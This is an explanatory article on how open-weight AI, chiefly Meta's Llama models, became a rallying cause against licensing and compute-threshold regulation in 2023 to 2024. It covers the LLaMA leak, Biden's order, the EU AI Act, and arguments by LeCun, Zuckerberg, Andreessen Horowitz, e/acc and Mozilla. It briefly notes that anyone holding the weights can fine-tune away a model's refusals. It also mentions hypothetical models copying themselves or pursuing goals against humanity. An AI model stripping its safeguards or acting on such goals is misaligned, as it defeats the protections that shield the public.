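# Open-weight AI as a rallying cause against safety regulation, 2023 to 2024

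## The Llama releases and the rules proposed for powerful models

In 2023 and 2024, politicians in the United States and the European Union drew up the first rules aimed at the most powerful AI models. Some wanted licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing such a model. Others preferred compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Opponents of both rallied mainly around the freedom to publish a finished model for anyone to download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the Llama models at the centre of the dispute, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly defended that freedom. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an online movement that calls itself effective accelerationism, Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) and an industry group named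 the AI Alliance, though their reasons only partly overlapped.

Campaigners usually spoke of "open source" AI, but most of the models they defended were open-weight. This is a looser condition, which a model meets if anyone can download its weights, even if the licence restricts their use and the training data is secret.

### What a release of weights gives away

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine what it produces in response to an input, according to the definition in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a call for comments from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The largest of the first Llama models had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) puts the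 training of that model at about 21 days on 2,048 high-end Nvidia chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without paying for that training.

Users of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can keep logs, block some requests, alter the model at any time or cut off a customer. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on examples they choose, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) advertised this freedom to developers, who could retrain the model on new data and run it anywhere, "all without sharing data with Meta". Anyone with the weights can also try to train away the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is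 stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

A developer also cannot take a release back. It can delete its own file and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but it cannot reach copies on private drives. A torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, has no central server to shut down. A licence restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom a court can find. Meta ran into most of these problems within a fortnight of announcing its first Llama model.

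### The leak of LLaMA and the senators' letter

Meta initially restricted access to LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, it offered four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (in practice another word for weights), under a noncommercial research licence. It would decide case by case which academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories would get access. Meta said it was sharing LLaMA because few researchers could afford to train or run such models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. In Touvron and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and it ran on a single graphics chip.

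On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous message board 4chan. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and said they matched. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing with researchers. Meta also appeared to be filing takedown requests, one of which cited copyright against a user's copy on the code-hosting site GitHub. That copy went offline, but the torrents remained available.

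How much this mattered in practice was less clear. LLaMA was a raw text predictor without the tuning that makes a chatbot easy to use, and Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that because nobody knew what such models could do, discussions of governance tended towards controlling both the models and the computers on which developers train them. By the end of the year, the White House had adopted a rule based on amounts of computation.

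The first official response came from Congress. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published, they began their argument by conceding that open software and data could be "an extraordinary resource for furthering science". They acknowledged that access to a full model allowed research that closed systems such as GPT-4 did not readily permit, and that it let a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities. They also accepted that concentrating AI expertise in a few firms might stifle competition and entrench the incumbents. These points made up much of the case that open-weight campaigners would make over the following year, though the two senators went on to propose licensing.

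They wrote that Meta appeared to have failed "to conduct any meaningful risk assessment", although it should have expected the model to spread, and that it had published far less about testing and safeguards than OpenAI had for GPT-4. Their evidence of actual harm was weak. They cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on it that its makers withdrew after it gave wrong and troubling answers. They also observed that LLaMA would write a note from a pretended son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but a swindler could easily write one without a language model. They argued more convincingly that a company can adapt a centralised model once abuse appears, whereas released models "will always be available to bad actors". Their questions to Zuckerberg included whether Meta had any policy for withholding a model above some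 level of capability or size.

### Llama 2, Llama 3 and the licence

Six weeks later Meta lifted its access restrictions. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, "free for research and commercial use", in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a version tuned for conversation. This time the company had taken many of the precautions the senators had found missing. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes safety tuning and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It says a 34-billion-parameter version was held back because there had not been time to red-team it sufficiently. The paper also reports that Llama 2 trailed the best closed models by a wide margin. The 70-billion model scored 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, and 29.9 against 67.0 on a test of writing code.

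That margin closed within a year. On 18 April 2024 Meta (2024) released Llama 3 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters and said that models of over 400 billion were still in training. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, followed on 23 July, the same day Zuckerberg published an open letter defending open source. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 405B model scored 87.3 on MMLU, compared with 85.1 for a version of GPT-4 and 89.1 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's ranking of models by general capability, places it second of 67 at its release. By June 2026 it stood 169th of 248. Few individuals could run it. Meta admitted that a model of this scale was a challenge for the average developer, and Meta itself had to halve the precision of the weights to fit them on a single server.

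All these models came with conditions. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needed separate permission, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The clause did not apply to companies that passed the threshold later. Meta also barred all users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, and required them to follow an acceptable use policy. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, guessed in an interview with Fortune (2023) that Meta had studied its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model and for what. Meta kept these terms for Llama 3. For Llama 3.1, it kept the 700 million clause but let developers use the model's output to improve other models, a change shown in the marked-up comparison *Llama 3 versus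 LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024).

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected Meta's use of the term because of these conditions. Under points 5 and 6 of that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. Meta's cap on large companies breaks point 5, and its list of forbidden uses breaks point 6. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the group accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the verdict on the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and also objected that later versions of the licence shut out people in the European Union. The group's case against Meta's use of "open source" is sound on the definition's own terms and does not depend on the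 secrecy of Meta's training data. It has little bearing on safety, though, because a person bent on misuse can do as much with weights under Meta's licence as with weights under a fully open one.

### Licensing proposals and compute thresholds

The licensing idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, three weeks before the senators' letter, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the same subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also said he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source work. Opponents of licensing would emphasise that Altman sold access to closed models.

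Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in an outline for legislation in September 2023. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI systems to be able to sue the companies responsible. Congress did not enact the outline, which was poorly suited to open-weight models. Withdrawing a licence could force a company to switch off a closed model, but it would not affect copies of weights already published. Effective licensing would therefore need the decisive check to come before release, which was the step open-weight developers feared most.

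President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required much less. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The wording about modification was clearly relevant to open weights, which anyone can fine-tune. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training runs, who held the weights, how it protected them and the results of its red-team tests, but it did not need permission to train or publish a model.

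For open weights, the order required only a consultation and a report. NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024. It asked, among other things, whether a count of operations was a useful long-term measure of risk and whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already spread. The agency published its report that July. President Trump revoked the order, including its 10²⁶ threshold, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

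The European Union set a threshold ten times lower, by statute. Under the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not remove these duties. Here too, exceeding the threshold does not in itself bar a company from publishing a model's weights.

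### Where the Llama models fell

Anyone can check which Llama models these lines would have caught. The standard estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) is one of many papers to use, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of words a model reads in training. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training procedure works out how to correct it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active part counts. The Llama models of 2023 and 2024 used all of theirs.

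The paper reports 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA, so the estimate is 6 × (65.2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The same calculation, using Meta's published counts, gives these estimates for its successors:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Relative to EU line, 10²⁵ | Relative to US line, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
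| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4% | 0.84% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

The last figure matches the one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. For Llama 2, that paper gives 1.8 trillion tokens and the model's own paper gives 2.0 trillion, but the difference is far too small to move the model across any of the thresholds. Meta said only that Llama 3 70B was trained on "over 15T" tokens, so 6.3 × 10²⁴ is slightly low. The model would have needed almost 24 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold.

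No Llama model of the period took 10²⁶ operations to train, and only the 405B took more than 10²⁵. The leaked model that had alarmed the senators used less than a hundredth of the computation at which Biden's order would have required Meta to report it. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training computation. Llama 3 8B, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the larger version, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than the original LLaMA model with eight times as many parameters.

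The American threshold was closer than it looks in the table. Llama 3.1 405B took some 45 times the computation of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released a year earlier, and a successor trained with 2.6 times as much computation as the 405B model would have exceeded 10²⁶. Meta could have reached that level by training a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens. Meta meant to go on publishing its largest models, and it was one generation away from the order's reporting duties.

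## The case against licensing and thresholds: LeCun, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and e/acc

Neither threshold stopped a developer from publishing weights, but opponents feared that compulsory checks before release would come next. Such checks rest on the belief that a powerful enough model could endanger the public, so opponents attacked that belief and the motives of the companies that encouraged it. They argued on different grounds, and some of their premises contradict one another.

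### LeCun on who will control AI

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning the public about the dangers of AI, and LeCun was saying they were wrong. He sounded most like a representative of Meta, his employer, when he appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023.

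In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun admitted that language models had surprised him by how well they worked, but said they had "limited abilities to reason" and were far from human intelligence. As an example, he said that a child readily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which household robots could not yet match. He argued that publishing models lets outsiders find weaknesses and gives a whole industry a common base to build on. He also made concessions that later disappeared from the campaign. He said that not every model could or should be open, and that Meta would welcome work with regulators on transparency requirements and red-teaming standards. He praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House.

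A month later LeCun was much blunter. In an October interview with the Financial Times, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he said that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of one, shapes the rules for its own benefit. He attributed the demand for rules to a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could develop AI safely. In a Twitter post on 29 October, he accused three people of lobbying for such capture: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few companies* names Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei. LeCun said that Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist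 Stuart Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition with their "fear-mongering".

The two positions are closer than they sound. In the October post LeCun still listed product regulation among the forces that should steer AI, and rejected regulation of research. That distinction, which most people would accept for a medicine or a car, is harder to apply to weights, because publishing them both shares a research result and distributes a finished product. A requirement that models pass red-teaming before release would count as product regulation for OpenAI but, on LeCun's view, might well count as a restriction on research for Meta.

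LeCun argued that existing language models do not understand the world, plan or truly reason, so human-like AI will need several conceptual breakthroughs. He told the Financial Times there was "no question" that machines would one day surpass people in most areas. This did not frighten him, because he thought intelligence does not entail a wish to dominate and engineers can build objectives and guardrails into the machines. He also expected people to rely on AI assistants in place of search engines. If regulation stifled open models, he argued, a handful of American and Chinese companies would control those assistants. He saw this as a grave risk to democracy and cultural diversity, and wrote in the post that it was what "keeps me up at night".

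LeCun's fear of concentration, if anything, grows as the models improve, since control of a stronger system is worth more. But his confidence that rules could wait depended on the models being weak, and by late 2026 his premise about reasoning no longer held, because language models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. His dishwasher example concerned competence in the physical world, and on that point he has not changed his position. Since 2022 he has proposed a different design, built around a "world model" that predicts how a situation will develop so that the machine can plan. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would pursue it.

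### Zuckerberg's letter

LeCun had told the senators that bad actors would try to use AI, as they do every technology, and mentioned phishing and misinformation, but he said little else about misuse. Mark Zuckerberg discussed misuse in more detail in the open letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, where he also explained why Meta releases its models.

Zuckerberg began with the history of Unix, an operating system that large computer companies once each developed in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could read and change, was at first only cheaper and easier to adapt. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions, and it now underlies most cloud computing and most mobile phones. He expected AI to go the same way. The comparison works well for cost and adaptability, but less well for how the product improves. Linux programmers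 send their corrections back to a shared body of code, whereas people who fine-tune Llama mostly produce their own variants, and Meta trained each new generation itself. Meta's licence also treats the largest companies differently, which the Linux licence does not.

Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional from intentional harm. Unintentional harm includes a model giving bad health advice or, in the scenarios that worry some researchers, copying itself or pursuing a goal at humanity's expense. He thought open models were safer in this respect because more people could examine and test them. Intentional harm comes from people who use a model to hurt others. He argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can hold individual criminals in check because they have far more computing power. He thought secrecy would not keep models from a rival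 state such as China, since spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

Zuckerberg took the idea of large defenders checking small attackers from Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people using less sophisticated ones. But Meta owns those networks, sees everything posted on them and can survive missing some attacks. A defender against an engineered pathogen has none of these advantages. One release could be enough to cause a disaster, and more computing power does not get people vaccinated. His argument is strongest for fraud, spam and some kinds of hacking, which were also the misuses people could observe in 2024.

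Zuckerberg was open about what Meta stood to gain. Apple had long restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed system. If outside developers adopted Llama, their tools and improvements would make it cheaper and better for Meta. And because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, giving them away cost it far less than it would have cost OpenAI. These were good reasons to publish, but only while Meta remained in that position. In July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

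### Andreessen Horowitz and the bootleggers

Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* noted that Zuckerberg had reached a similar conclusion to Marc Andreessen, a longtime Meta board member. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had a different stake from Meta's because it invests in start-ups, many of which would rather build on a free model than rent one from OpenAI. TIME, citing The Information, reported that the firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

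*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) set out the firm's case on 6 June 2023, the day Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Andreessen described AI as a technology that people own and control like any other. He wrote that it "doesn't have goals", in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, and that it will not want to kill anyone because it is no more alive than a toaster. His claim is much stronger than LeCun's, but his argument for it is weaker. A chess program is not alive either, yet its moves reliably lead towards checkmate, and people who worry about an AI system's goals usually mean only that kind of behaviour. LeCun, by contrast, expected machines to overtake people and proposed to make them safe by giving them the right objectives.

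Andreessen explained support for AI regulation with an economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists backed the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers backed it because they would profit from selling illegal drink. He cast researchers who fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of the leading AI companies as the bootleggers, who hope for a cartel that government protects from start-ups and open source. Fortune (2023) reported that he extended the analogy on a podcast a month later. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* still used the analogy, and presented the firm's political programme as the answer to such alliances.

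The bootleggers-and-Baptists story draws attention to who gains from a rule, and Altman's enthusiasm for licensing gave Andreessen an obvious example. But it can't show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger. It also applies to the opponents of licensing, since a16z and Meta each had a financial interest in avoiding it, whatever they sincerely believed.

Andreessen wanted open source AI to "freely proliferate" with no regulatory barriers, and he repeated the request in a written statement to a Senate forum in October 2023. He accepted that criminals would use AI, but said that existing laws already covered most of what they might do and that governments should use AI to strengthen their defences. He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI before the West did. His firm raised American leadership again in August 2024, in a letter to the legislator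 who introduced a Californian safety bill (a16z, 2024).

Letting open models proliferate freely is hard to reconcile with a race against China, because Chinese developers can download the same files as everyone else. LeCun told the Senate that open development would let Americans improve their models faster than adversaries could access and build on them. That may be true of the skills a laboratory gains, but it can't be true of the weights, which reach everyone at once. Zuckerberg did address this problem, arguing that China would steal closed models anyway.

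Andreessen used harsher language that autumn in a second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed "trust and safety" among the enemies of progress and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Fortune (2023) reported that he called this "a form of murder".

Within days of Biden's executive order, the firm sent the president a letter objecting to it. According to the Press Herald, the signers included the heads of the coding company Replit, the e-commerce company Shopify and the French open-weight developer Mistral, in which a16z led an investment the following month. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He described the engineers and entrepreneurs who stayed out of politics as a "silent majority". Even Meta's largest open model was then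 far below the order's reporting threshold, so the signers had more reason to worry about the criteria the Commerce Department might replace it with than about the threshold itself. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

Casado put the whole case to another Senate forum on 6 December 2023. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) opens with "The Threat of AI Doomerism". "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. Casado wrote that such people offered little or no data and drew attention away from existing problems such as cybersecurity and consumer data protection. He then turned to a "prohibition" of open source AI, which neither the senators' outline nor Biden's order contained, though a strict licence could have amounted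 to one for the largest models. He was more persuasive on universities, whose researchers cannot afford to train large models and would be shut out of much of the field if companies stopped publishing them. The two senators had conceded nearly the same thing in June.

### The claim that the black box was solved

Casado also argued that openness makes AI more secure. He used an old principle from software, that if anyone can read the code, thousands of people will look for flaws and somebody will find them. This principle fits weights poorly. A programmer can read a line of code and work out what it does, but can learn almost nothing by looking at a file of weights, which holds billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

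Casado addressed the difficulty in one sentence, telling the senators that recent advances in the industry had "now solved this problem". Andreessen had made the same claim in his October statement, and the firm repeated it in the letter to Biden and later in evidence to the British Parliament.

The statement was false. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how models work internally, had explained parts of some models but could not explain in general why a large language model answered as it did. Neel Nanda, who runs this work at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was untrue. Amodei, whose company Anthropic has invested heavily in the field, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes his remark as accurate about the inner workings of these networks.

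Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the claim was not true. John Carmack, the programmer known for the video game Doom, had signed the letter to Biden but said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about that issue. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports both admissions. It is a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two campaigners for a halt to advanced AI. They add that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signer asked either government to correct the record. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a polemic against the firm's lobbying, reports that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months after the retraction. LeCun had also signed the letter, and he had less excuse than Carmack because he had spent his career on neural networks.

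Without the claim, the argument for security through openness is narrower but still has some merit. The same page describes an experiment by Transluce, an independent laboratory, on a small version of Llama 3.1 that wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in the model, and trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. Some of the neurons most active during the wrong answer responded to dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Outsiders could do this because Meta had published the weights. However, tracing one arithmetic mistake took a research team considerable ingenuity, so the work was very different from thousands of volunteers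 reading through code.

### Effective accelerationism

The campaign's most extreme wing started on Twitter. In May 2022 an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", soon shortened to e/acc. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, which had funded much early work on AI safety. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, and reports that Jezos admitted the announcement was partly a provocation. In December 2023 Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded the AI hardware company Extropic, and Verdon confirmed it.

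In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos bases the movement's theory on thermodynamics. He holds that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy. In his account, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence is a later one that arose because it helps living things find resources. He sees companies and states as larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources to the most useful of them. He thinks the movement should help this process along.

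Jezos argues that a regulator's interventions won't work as intended, because it has a simple model of a chaotic system and incomplete information about it. Worse, in his view, regulation makes everyone behave more alike. In his version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. If every organism is equally fit, selection has no effect and improvement stops. Rules that suppress variety among technologies would therefore slow progress towards better ones.

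Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms that reproduce, and Jezos does not show that it holds for companies or AI models. Even if it did, "fit" in the theorem means good at leaving descendants, and a harmful product can be good at that too. The larger problem is that the universe favouring something does not mean people should want it. A commenter under the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

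The notes do not discuss open weights, but open weights suited the movement because thousands of people can alter a published model in different directions, beyond the reach of any central authority. According to Best of AI's summary of the Forbes article, Verdon wanted AI open-sourced and regarded the AI safety industry as a pretext for securing more control. LeCun said something similar about the big companies, though he did not argue from physics.

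But the allies disagreed sharply about the future of humanity. LeCun expected people to remain in charge of machines cleverer than themselves, and Andreessen thought the machines would never be more than tools. Jezos wrote that e/acc had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and that consciousness would have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. This comes close to confirming the fear that AI will replace people. But e/acc's founders did not reject all safety work. Bayeslord wrote that the movement valued work on making AI reliable, and wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" to lose.

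Most people who adopted the label seem to have been drawn more to the movement's mood than to its metaphysics. The New Atlantis lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures it attracted, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. Andreessen included Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. The movement divided people into builders and "decels", short for decelerationists, which let investors portray regulation as timidity. The musician Grimes warned the founders in 2023 that they were frightening people at non-profits into pushing for government regulation. In early 2024, people from the movement began lobbying in Washington through their own group, the Alliance for the Future, led by the writer Brian Chau.

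## Mozilla, the AI Alliance and the fights over legislation

Andreessen Horowitz and the effective accelerationists wanted almost no rules for AI, but many other defenders of open models favoured regulation, and some had spent years asking governments to be stricter with technology companies. They could sign a general statement in favour of openness alongside LeCun. Bills divided the allies more, because each had to decide which specific duties to accept.

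### Mozilla's joint statement

Mozilla published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order and the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on the most powerful models and the disasters they might cause. Mozilla worried that fear of such disasters would lead governments to shut down open models.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks closed models are safe, but it does not address the senators' point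 that released models stay available to bad actors.

The signatories warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, but did not say what the right kind would be, and they admitted they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. This vagueness allowed very different people to sign. They included LeCun and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, but also Joy Buolamwini, who showed that commercial facial-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Buolamwini and Kak both want governments to regulate AI companies more. More than 1,800 people eventually signed.

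A week later, *A Third Way on AI* (2023) gave Mozilla's own view, which combined open source with "well-designed regulation" and open markets. Mozilla welcomed much of Biden's order, which Andreessen Horowitz was objecting to at about the same time. Mozilla opposed licensing for language models because it thought licensing would concentrate the industry further. But it also dismissed self-regulation by AI companies as not really governance, and it wanted competition authorities to stop dominant firms from buying up their rivals, as social media platforms had done. Meta, for example, had bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Mozilla also conceded that open source "can be twisted to further consolidate power", and linked to a paper co-written by one of Kak's colleagues at AI Now.

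### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Its announcement listed Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the physics laboratory CERN, many universities and two American government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Most of its aims were practical. Members would build safety tests and tools, develop open models in more languages, improve the software that runs AI chips and train more people to use AI.

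The AI Alliance's one explicit policy aim was to inform policymakers about "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation for AI". Precision regulation is IBM's term for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. An IBM executive had recommended it to senators at the hearing where Sam Altman proposed licensing. Under such rules, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would have legal duties, but the company that published the model's weights mostly would not. This approach works for discrimination and careless deployment, where regulators can find a responsible organisation. It offers little protection against someone who downloads a model to commit a crime and doesn't intend to follow rules on its use.

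OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not join the AI Alliance. They had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Mozilla and Mistral were not founding members either, so the Alliance never represented the whole open-weight side.

IBM accused the companies absent from the AI Alliance of using fear to shape the rules. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023), Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, called their conduct "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach". He compared it to Microsoft's old opposition to free software that competed with Windows and Office. IBM had its own stake because it owns Red Hat, which makes money by supporting open-source software. The charge was easier to make in December 2023, when few bills existed, than the following summer, when most of the companies Padilla had in mind lobbied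 against the strictest bill then before an American legislature.

### The European exemption

When the Alliance launched, European negotiators were days from agreeing the AI Act and still arguing over open-source models. Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and Creative Commons had asked that summer for clearer protection for people who publish models. The French government wanted more, and in November it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that the Act leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct and impose binding rules only on their uses. Mistral, which had released its first open-weight model in September, lobbied for much the same thing. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. He and Jean-Noël Barrot, who held the digital portfolio in 2023, had both signed Mozilla's statement.

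On 8 December the negotiators reached a compromise that kept binding duties for general-purpose models but exempted free and open-source models from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

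The exemption lapses if a model carries systemic risk, because publishing a model discloses much of what the waived documents would contain but does not show whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. The Act's preamble adds that compliance measures may be harder to carry out once a developer has released such a model openly. Among the Llama models of the period, only the 405B was large enough to risk losing the exemption this way. The smaller ones have a licensing problem, because the European Commission, in guidelines issued in 2025, ruled out licences that restrict use according to a company's number of users, as Meta's does with its 700 million clause.

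Mistral's first models came under a standard open-source licence and had no such difficulty. But in February 2024, weeks after the governments approved the final text, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, only as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled after months of hearing arguments about European independence and open source.

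### What SB 1047 required

The biggest American fight was over SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, and test the model before release for its ability to cause "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

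Wiener stressed that nobody would need a licence. Developers would judge the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could sue those that judged badly. A company that publishes weights would still face a check before release, though a much milder one than under the federal licensing proposals.

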